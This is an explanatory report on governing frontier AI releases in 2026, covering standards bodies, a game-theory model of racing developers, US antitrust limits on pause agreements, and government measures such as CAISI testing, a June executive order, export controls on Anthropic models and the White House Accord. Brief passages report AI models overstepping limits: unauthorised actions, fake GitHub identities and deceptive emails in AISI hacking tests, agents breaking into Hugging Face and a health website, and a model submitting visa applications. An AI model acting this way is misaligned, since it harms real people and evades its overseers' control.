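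Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made a similar charge about the AI Act standards in its complaint to the Ombudsman. The Commission replied that the work needs industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts.

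That only partly answers the charge, because the questionnaire counted people rather than hours. The Commission also admitted that it could not see which companies or groups individual experts worked for. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents private, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who said what. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

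The smaller groups do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that is writing the European standards on risk and quality management. The EU also pays consumer, environmental and trade union organisations to take part in standards work. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public consultation, an opportunity outsiders did not have with OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

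The best argument for ISO and IEC is their international reach. The United States and China both take part in their AI committee, as do countries such as Brazil and India, which have no leading developer but will be affected by the results. None of the voluntary efforts between 2019 and 2023 included such a wide range of countries, and neither the United States nor China had signed the Paris call of November 2026. A committee of this kind is a reasonable place to seek a rule that both a Chinese publisher of open weights and an American seller of closed models could regard as fair.

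The same openness makes the work slow. Interviewees said newcomers who could not attend regularly often reopened questions the others had nearly settled. One estimated that it takes more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, which is as long as some standards take to write. The European Commission has proposed reforms that would cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Four years would still be far too long for a test of frontier models.

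Roberts and Ziosi therefore propose dividing the work. Formal organisations would standardise well-understood practices at a general level, and faster bodies such as government AI safety institutes would write the detailed tests. An ISO standard might require a developer to test for hacking ability before release and refer to a test that an institute updates every few months. This seems the most workable role for the formal organisations. But whoever updated the test could make it easier or harder to pass, so they would need to be nearly as widely trusted as ISO.

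### Three ways to involve the safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries that could write standards with the institutes' help. The institutes have technical staff and the standing of a government body, and some already test models. The first group is the European Union and the ten countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, that originally signed the Seoul Declaration, a statement from an AI summit in May 2024. The ratings in the table are the paper's judgements rather than measurements.

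| Who takes part | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC committee, with the institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

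A release standard would need safety thresholds, and the paper assigns these to the Seoul signatories, the group it rates lowest for legitimacy. This is sensible because countries with similar values and risk tolerance will agree on a threshold sooner, but the group leaves out China. In 2024 China was already drafting its own standard, with specific tests that a generative AI model would have to pass before its developer could register it. One government can write a release test if it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. However, Chinese work on AI standards was mainly about recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and content security, and Western governments would be unlikely to adopt Chinese rules on content.

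The paper suggests that the Seoul group could later submit its standards to the ISO/IEC committee. China would then get a vote on a threshold written by others. Until then, Chinese developers would have little reason to follow it. The test behind the threshold might also stop working before the committee finished.

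## Competition between developers and the limits of antitrust law

Even if a committee could write a release test quickly, a company that holds its model back until it passes may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't wait. The companies could promise each other to wait, but in the United States such a promise between competitors may violate antitrust law.

### A race between two developers

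Suppose developers A and B each have a new model that is nearly ready. Each can release it now or wait a year while both models go through a common safety test. The table gives invented payoffs for that year, which combine each company's profit with its share of the damage if something goes wrong. A's payoff comes first.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A releases** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

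Developers A and B would both rather wait together than release together. But if B waits, A gets 8 by releasing and 6 by waiting, and if B releases, A gets 3 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Either way, A does better by releasing. The same is true of B, so both release and get 3 each.

More cautious developers can also both release untested systems. Suppose each company fears the consequences of an untested release enough that releasing alone is worth only 5 to it. A now prefers to wait if it is sure that B will. If A thinks B will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 6p + 1(1 − p) on average and releasing is worth 5p + 3(1 − p). Waiting is better only if p is above two-thirds. Two developers who prefer caution will therefore both release if each is only 60% sure that the other will wait. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the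 Future of Life Institute that calls this situation "Trust".

If A and B in the first table have promised to wait and can see what the other does, each can respond to a breach. If A releases immediately and B follows three months later, A earns at a rate of 8 for three months and 3 for nine. Its average for the year is 4.25, less than the 6 it would earn by waiting, so A has reason to keep its promise. With these numbers, an immediate breach pays only if B takes more than about seven months to respond. A breach near the end of the year would still pay, because B would have little time left to respond. B's only response is also to release an untested model of its own, which does little to help the public.

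Outsiders can easily see when a developer releases a model, but it is much harder for them to see whether it ran the agreed test honestly or what it is training. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering questions.

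A penalty would remove the need for trust. If a regulator fines any developer 3 for releasing early, A's payoff from releasing early is 5 if B waits and 0 if B also releases early. A's payoffs from waiting are 6 and 1 in the same two cases, so A waits whatever it expects B to do. If the regulator catches only half of all breaches, the fine must exceed 4 to deter early release. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with banking supervisors, arguing that the supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

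A third developer, C, that never joined the agreement can still undo it. If C releases, A and B lose customers by waiting, and the public is exposed to an untested model anyway. Suppose waiting together is then worth only 2 to each of them, while releasing together is still worth 3. Both would want to drop the agreement even if they trusted each other completely. If C's model is much weaker than theirs, waiting might still be worth 5. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends on how far behind the outsiders are, and by 2026 the best Chinese open models were only a few months behind.

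### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic changed its policy much as one would expect from the example. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The remaining promises to delay depend on whether Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards. In the example, a clear lead means that C is far behind, and strong safeguards elsewhere mean that B is waiting too.

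Anthropic argued against pausing alone in a June 2026 essay on AI systems that build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. If the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime, everyone could be less safe. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

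Felstead agrees that one company could achieve little alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, and none could have been confident that the others would pause if it did.

A conditional promise still requires somebody to go first. If two developers each promise to wait as long as the other does, both can release on the same day without breaking their word. An unconditional pledge at least gives the other developer something to rely on. Mowshowitz objects more broadly, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic hopes to set an example for other companies to copy but also pushes them to go faster by building ever more capable models. Karpf thinks that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be reconciled,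 and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

Developers sometimes wait without an agreement. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed training its next models by at least six weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He is right that a bad enough release would hurt the company, and that a few weeks' delay may do it little harm. But the company would bear only part of the damage from a bad release, so it will tend to stop waiting sooner than the public would like.

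### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Two companies deciding whether to charge a high price would face much the same payoff table. Both do best if both keep the price high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Antitrust law is meant to stop them from agreeing not to undercut each other, because customers gain when they compete. A court therefore has reason to be suspicious when competitors say they need to restrain each other.

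Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, regardless of the reasons for them. These include price fixing and bare agreements to limit output. Felstead defines limiting output as limiting the production, development or availability of a product.

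Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In the *Professional Engineers* case of 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concludes that courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry. He acknowledges that a judge might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who had bought nothing from the companies.

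Courts are much more tolerant of technical standards. The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) that the Supreme Court first approved standard setting by competitors in 1925, in a case about maple flooring. In the 1960s it came close to treating private safety standards as illegal per se, but courts now apply the rule of reason unless the standard is a cover for a cartel. In *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators, a manufacturer challenged a standards organisation that had rejected its design. The court said a challenger must show either discrimination in favour of its competitors or conduct that, as a whole, was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

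Congress added some protection in 2004, when it extended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to standards organisations. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work. If an organisation notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of that work in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. To qualify, the organisation must have open and balanced procedures, seek consensus and allow appeals.

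This protection does not cover the companies that take part. ISO-style procedures would fit the statute far better than private meetings between three developers, but a plaintiff could still sue the developers for triple damages. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight likewise considers the Act only a partial protection for companies that want to slow AI development together.

A standards organisation can also be liable for what its volunteers do, as the Supreme Court ruled in the 1982 *Hydrolevel* case against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water got too low. An executive of a competitor sat on the society's boiler committee, and the competitor arranged for the society to send a letter suggesting that such a device did not meet its safety code. The competitor's salespeople then used the letter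 to discourage customers. The Court held the society liable because the people involved had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

A body that judged AI models would face antitrust risk if one developer's employees reviewed another's model. Excluding those employees would reduce that risk but might leave too few reviewers who understand the models.

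### Four kinds of agreement

Developers take the least legal risk when they share vulnerabilities. In 2014 the DOJ and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical details such as the signature of an attack and the defence against it, but not prices, output or business plans. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, the statement could serve as a model for sharing weaknesses in AI systems. For example, one developer could tell another that a certain kind of request gets round its filters.

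Even useful sharing can exclude outsiders. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing exchange security information and can use Claude Mythos Preview, which outsiders cannot use. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 newsletter, cites an argument in ProMarket that this arrangement could violate the Sherman Act. The argument would be weaker if competitors could join on reasonable terms.

Agreeing on a test is probably lawful if each developer decides for itself what to do about the result. Fladgate reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a contract to test each other's models for vulnerabilities. Each would access the other's models through an API and promise not to keep the other's data. The contract would cover only models already on sale, so it would not affect when either company released a new one.

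A pass mark is harder to classify because it can keep a product off the market. Suppose the members of a standards body agree not to release any model that takes harmful action outside its assignment in more than 5% of test runs. Hovenkamp says that members of a standards organisation may agree not to use or sell a product that the organisation has identified as unsafe. The 5% limit would be easier to defend because it concerns a property of the model, applies to every member and lets a developer release its model as soon as it passes.

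Suppose an AI standards body allows models to fail in at most 5% of runs, when its three largest members' models fail in 4% and a cheaper competitor's model fails in 6%. The competitor will ask why the limit is 5%. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a vote at a fire-safety organisation to keep plastic pipes out of its code, regardless of their merits. The AI standards body would need to explain why 5% is safe enough and 6% is not, so the lack of an agreed failure rate is also a legal problem.

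An agreement to delay releases carries the most risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to stopping. If each decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the developers are still in the situation shown in the first table. If they sign a contract to stop together, a court may treat it as a bare limit on output, which is illegal per se. Felstead considers a third version, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still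 hold back another company's product.

To make a joint pause work, developers would have to commit themselves, report failures, check on each other and punish anyone who broke the agreement. These changes made waiting worthwhile in the example, but they would also be a plaintiff's best evidence that the companies had restrained trade together. Developers could probably defend a pass mark set by an open standards body that gave reasons for the limit, even if it delayed some releases. A promise that nobody will release anything before June would be much harder to defend.

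### The debate over a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that the government need not join these discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

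The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind endorsed his call the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI added that the companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of themselves and other subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or to the companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

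The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and executives' public praise for the same essay seems weak evidence of one. But even a weak suit can discourage cooperation. Felstead had warned in June that a company's lawyers must consider years of litigation and triple damages, as well as state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

Current and former antitrust officials mostly opposed an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from competitors. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective AI products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the DOJ's antitrust division in the same period, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, so companies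 do not need an exemption for it. Mondaq's analysis quotes all three.

Kanter's answer works for shared vulnerabilities and probably for joint tests, but it offers little to a company that wants a binding agreement on delay. Hovenkamp points out a different weakness in Khan's answer, which is that courts and regulators usually act after a product has done harm. If that were enough, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations write safety standards in advance. He favours a properly run standards organisation, perhaps with government members. He thinks a bare agreement to restrain innovation is unlikely to survive in court, although a serious enough threat might change that. He also thinks companies that maximise profit cannot be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation and would probably choose far too little.

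The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests a possible motive for a joint slowdown. Developers spend enormous sums on training, and slowing down together would let them spend less without fear that a competitor would overtake them. They would benefit in this way even if every safety concern were sincere, so sincerity is not a good test of whether to grant an antitrust waiver. The terms the waiver would let them agree on matter more. Permission to discuss test results would protect them from competition much less than permission to set a common pace of development.

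By October, it was unclear how broad a waiver the companies wanted. Amodei had asked for a narrow one, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

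The DOJ did not offer a waiver, but Stanley Woodward, the head of its antitrust division, said on 17 September that any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting. He said none had asked for one. He was considering whether to update the 2014 statement on cyberattacks to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. A company can also describe a planned collaboration to the DOJ and ask whether the department would bring a case, a procedure called a business review. The DOJ's guidance and review letters do not bind private plaintiffs or the states, though a court may find them persuasive.

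Companies had less general guidance after December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described some arrangements that would normally be legally safe. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not published one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most of the experts quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. As of 4 December 2026, neither the DOJ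 nor the FTC appears to have issued guidance on AI safety agreements.

Congress could avoid most of the problem by imposing the rule itself. Felstead points out that companies are not conspiring when they obey a law that requires them all to stop at a given threshold. Such a law could also impose the penalty that made waiting the better choice in the example, and it could apply to American developers that refuse to join a voluntary agreement.

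Several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. These bills would impose rules on developers, whereas an antitrust waiver would leave the companies to agree on rules among themselves.

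## Governments as conveners

AI release lacks a default convener, and governments are obvious candidates for the role. They can impose rules that competing developers might not be legally allowed to agree on among themselves, and they can penalise developers who break them. Companies also find it hard to refuse a president's invitation. Since 2023, governments have held summits, set up testing institutes and collected promises from developers. In June 2026 the United States went further and forced a company to withdraw two models.

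### What remains of the early commitments

In July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced their promises on safety, security and trust, including one to test systems before release with help from outside experts. The companies did not agree on a test result that would stop a release. Outside testing has since become normal among the largest American developers and is the main part of the 2023 commitments that remains.

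At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. One signatory was the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai). This was probably the closest that a government-led meeting has brought American and Chinese developers to a common release rule. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody was responsible for checking whether a model had crossed them. The frameworks are still in place, but the promise not to deploy has weakened, since Anthropic has dropped its own pledge to pause.

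The summits continued, but their focus changed. MeriTalk contrasts the 2023 declaration from Bletchley in Britain, which had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety, with the later New Delhi declaration, which emphasized "industry-led voluntary measures".

The testing institutes have lasted better, perhaps because they have staff and a regular task. Britain's AISI was still testing unreleased models in 2026, though its testing has also proved risky. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's hacking tests in July. For example, the models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

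### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The American institute, founded in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to their models before public release, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had made in 2024. CAISI tests whether models can hack or help with biological and chemical weapons. By May it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

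Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model can break into a water company's control system. It can tell the developer, suggest a repair, test the repaired version and warn other parts of the government, but it cannot require the repair, impose a fine, or delay or forbid the release. The developer can release the model the next day if its executives think their filters are good enough. CAISI also cannot insist on seeing the next model, because the agreements are voluntary.

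A bad result can still matter, because executives would have to explain later why they had ignored a government warning, and an official with other powers might act on the result. But that official would be deciding under a law written for some other purpose.

CAISI's position was also weak. Bills to establish it permanently in law had not passed. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of director after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Conflicts of interest are a reasonable concern, but many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a leading developer, so a strict rule against such ties would leave few candidates.

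### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, which BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes as one of two notable differences from the draft.

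The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also sets up a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

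The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, who may get it before the public does. If a developer plans to give a covered model to banks and hospitals on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August. That is 60 days before the public release, but the order's access period covers only the first 30.

The order has two large gaps as a release rule. It covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus. It also attaches no consequence to a worrying result, and Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless finds "significant institutional architecture" in the order. That seems right, because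 an administration that later wanted compulsory review would already have a benchmark and officials used to running it.

The order also spread the work across several agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead it, and they must consult Commerce through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI had signed its five agreements only weeks earlier.

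### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped a release anyway. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

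The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained, so Americans lost access too.

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Export controls usually work through public lists of goods and destinations, but with an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something no list covers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters named particular customers, and no earlier letter had barred every foreigner in the world.

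According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter cited two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns use by foreign military intelligence. Just Security, writing before the letter was public, had guessed that it relied on a different power, which covers exports that could help make weapons of mass destruction.

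Neither provision clearly fits. Harvard Law Review points out that nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply. The weights stay on the company's servers. A manual that a model writes for a foreign customer might count as exported technology, but that would hardly justify requiring a license for ordinary replies, such as one about cooking.

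On paper, the suspension did not contradict the June order. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. But a developer reading the order in early June would have had good reason to think that Washington had decided not to require permission.

The Commerce Department soon reversed itself, and the whole episode lasted 18 days. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter of that date recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but gave no details. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

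Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Acting without their review is faster, which is useful if a model is dangerous. But the department did not publish a test that Anthropic had failed, and when it lifted the controls, it did not publish one that Anthropic had passed. Other developers therefore could not learn from the case what would get their own models suspended.

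Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as wanting a statutory process for blocking unsafe deployments that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security doubted that the department could offer this under existing law. Without broader safety rules, the department might only be able to send private letters to individual companies.

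Export controls also suit closed models much better than open ones. American export rules generally do not apply to technology that anyone can already get without restriction, so a letter sent after a developer published a model's weights would achieve little. A Chinese developer that publishes a model from China is also not exporting anything from the United States.

### From talks to an unpublished framework

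By early July the administration was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, cites a Financial Times report that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could access them in the United States and abroad. This sounded close to what Solaiman found missing in 2023.

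On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to a framework at the White House, which the administration did not plan to publish. People familiar with the process told reporters that it covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose "national security risks", but one of Nolan's sources said that it defines neither term clearly. A developer can hand over a nearly launch-ready model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies review it.

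While the government has the model, the developer would reportedly hold it in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. If so, the framework would reduce internal use of an unreleased model for up to a month, whereas most release rules don't cover internal use.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. That could help their developers, who avoid a review, or hurt them if customers come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. The framework would therefore not cover the Chinese models that most worry the US government.

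Critics from different camps disliked the secrecy. The non-profit group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public.

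The government could publish which models its review covers and what result would concern it, while keeping the test questions secret. Without that information, a small developer cannot prepare for the review, and another country cannot adopt the same standard. There is a reasonable case for keeping the questions themselves secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, and a list of dangerous hacking tasks might help attackers.

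The administration also had a draft order for a public-private body, but the draft stalled. What it produced next was a set of promises.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The Accord and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" are the same document. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes a single page with both titles, and Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that Trump posted the Joint Commitment online under the Accord's name.

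The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes each company's promise of four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for misbehaviour such as hacking, during both training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems. Including training is an improvement on a rule about release alone, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

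The Accord does not contain a release test. The company would decide what its controls are meant to do, and the auditor would assess whether they do it. Suppose a developer's policy is to release any model that takes harmful action outside its assignment in fewer than 10% of test runs. An auditor could confirm that the developer measured the rate properly and applied its limit, and a model that failed 9% of the time would go on sale with a clean audit. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness.

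National Law Review also notes that the Accord has no penalties, no supervising agency, no qualifications for auditors and no duty to publish audit findings. The Accord does not explain what the board committee must do about a serious problem. Trump called it "morally binding", but it may have slightly more force than that. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, suggests that the agency could punish broken promises. He thinks the document is a positive step in many ways but that it does not make clear when the government may intervene.

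The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. This is the closest the Accord comes to convening. But the companies would hold the discussion among themselves, and a voluntary document cannot exempt their meetings from antitrust law.

Trump then appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, were to head it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. In its first action, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers.

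The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for a system through which developers would warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, and for the president's science advisers to report on risk. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

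CNA (2026) reports that members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026 and set dates for carrying out the Accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards it is meant to audit against are due. As of 4 December 2026 none of these deadlines had passed, and none concerns the release of a model.

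### Powers and promises outside Washington

The European Union has stronger written powers over release than any of the American arrangements except export controls. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using an API or the source code. It can then request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

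A developer that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

Developers can put a model on the European market without the Commission's prior approval, and the Code of Practice lets developers define acceptable risk in their own frameworks. The Commission's power is therefore mainly to correct a release afterwards. This can work well for a closed model, but not for copies of open weights.

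Australia may get a regulator with a narrower job. The government announced the plan on 10 November, the same day as the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had infiltrated a government health website. According to Piper Alderman, frontier companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. None of these duties requires companies to get permission before a release. The government had not said when the rules would start or how it would decide which companies they cover.

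The Paris call, also from November, is international but voluntary. According to BetaKit, six governments backed it, those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies joined, including Mistral, Canada's Cohere and two of the leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's list does not include Google, Meta, Britain, or the United States and China, the two governments that could compel most of the other leading developers.

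American states have binding laws, but these mostly concern what developers disclose. According to Tam, California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits of whether companies comply with their obligations. A state can therefore more easily punish a developer for hiding its framework or an incident than for releasing a dangerous model that it has documented properly.

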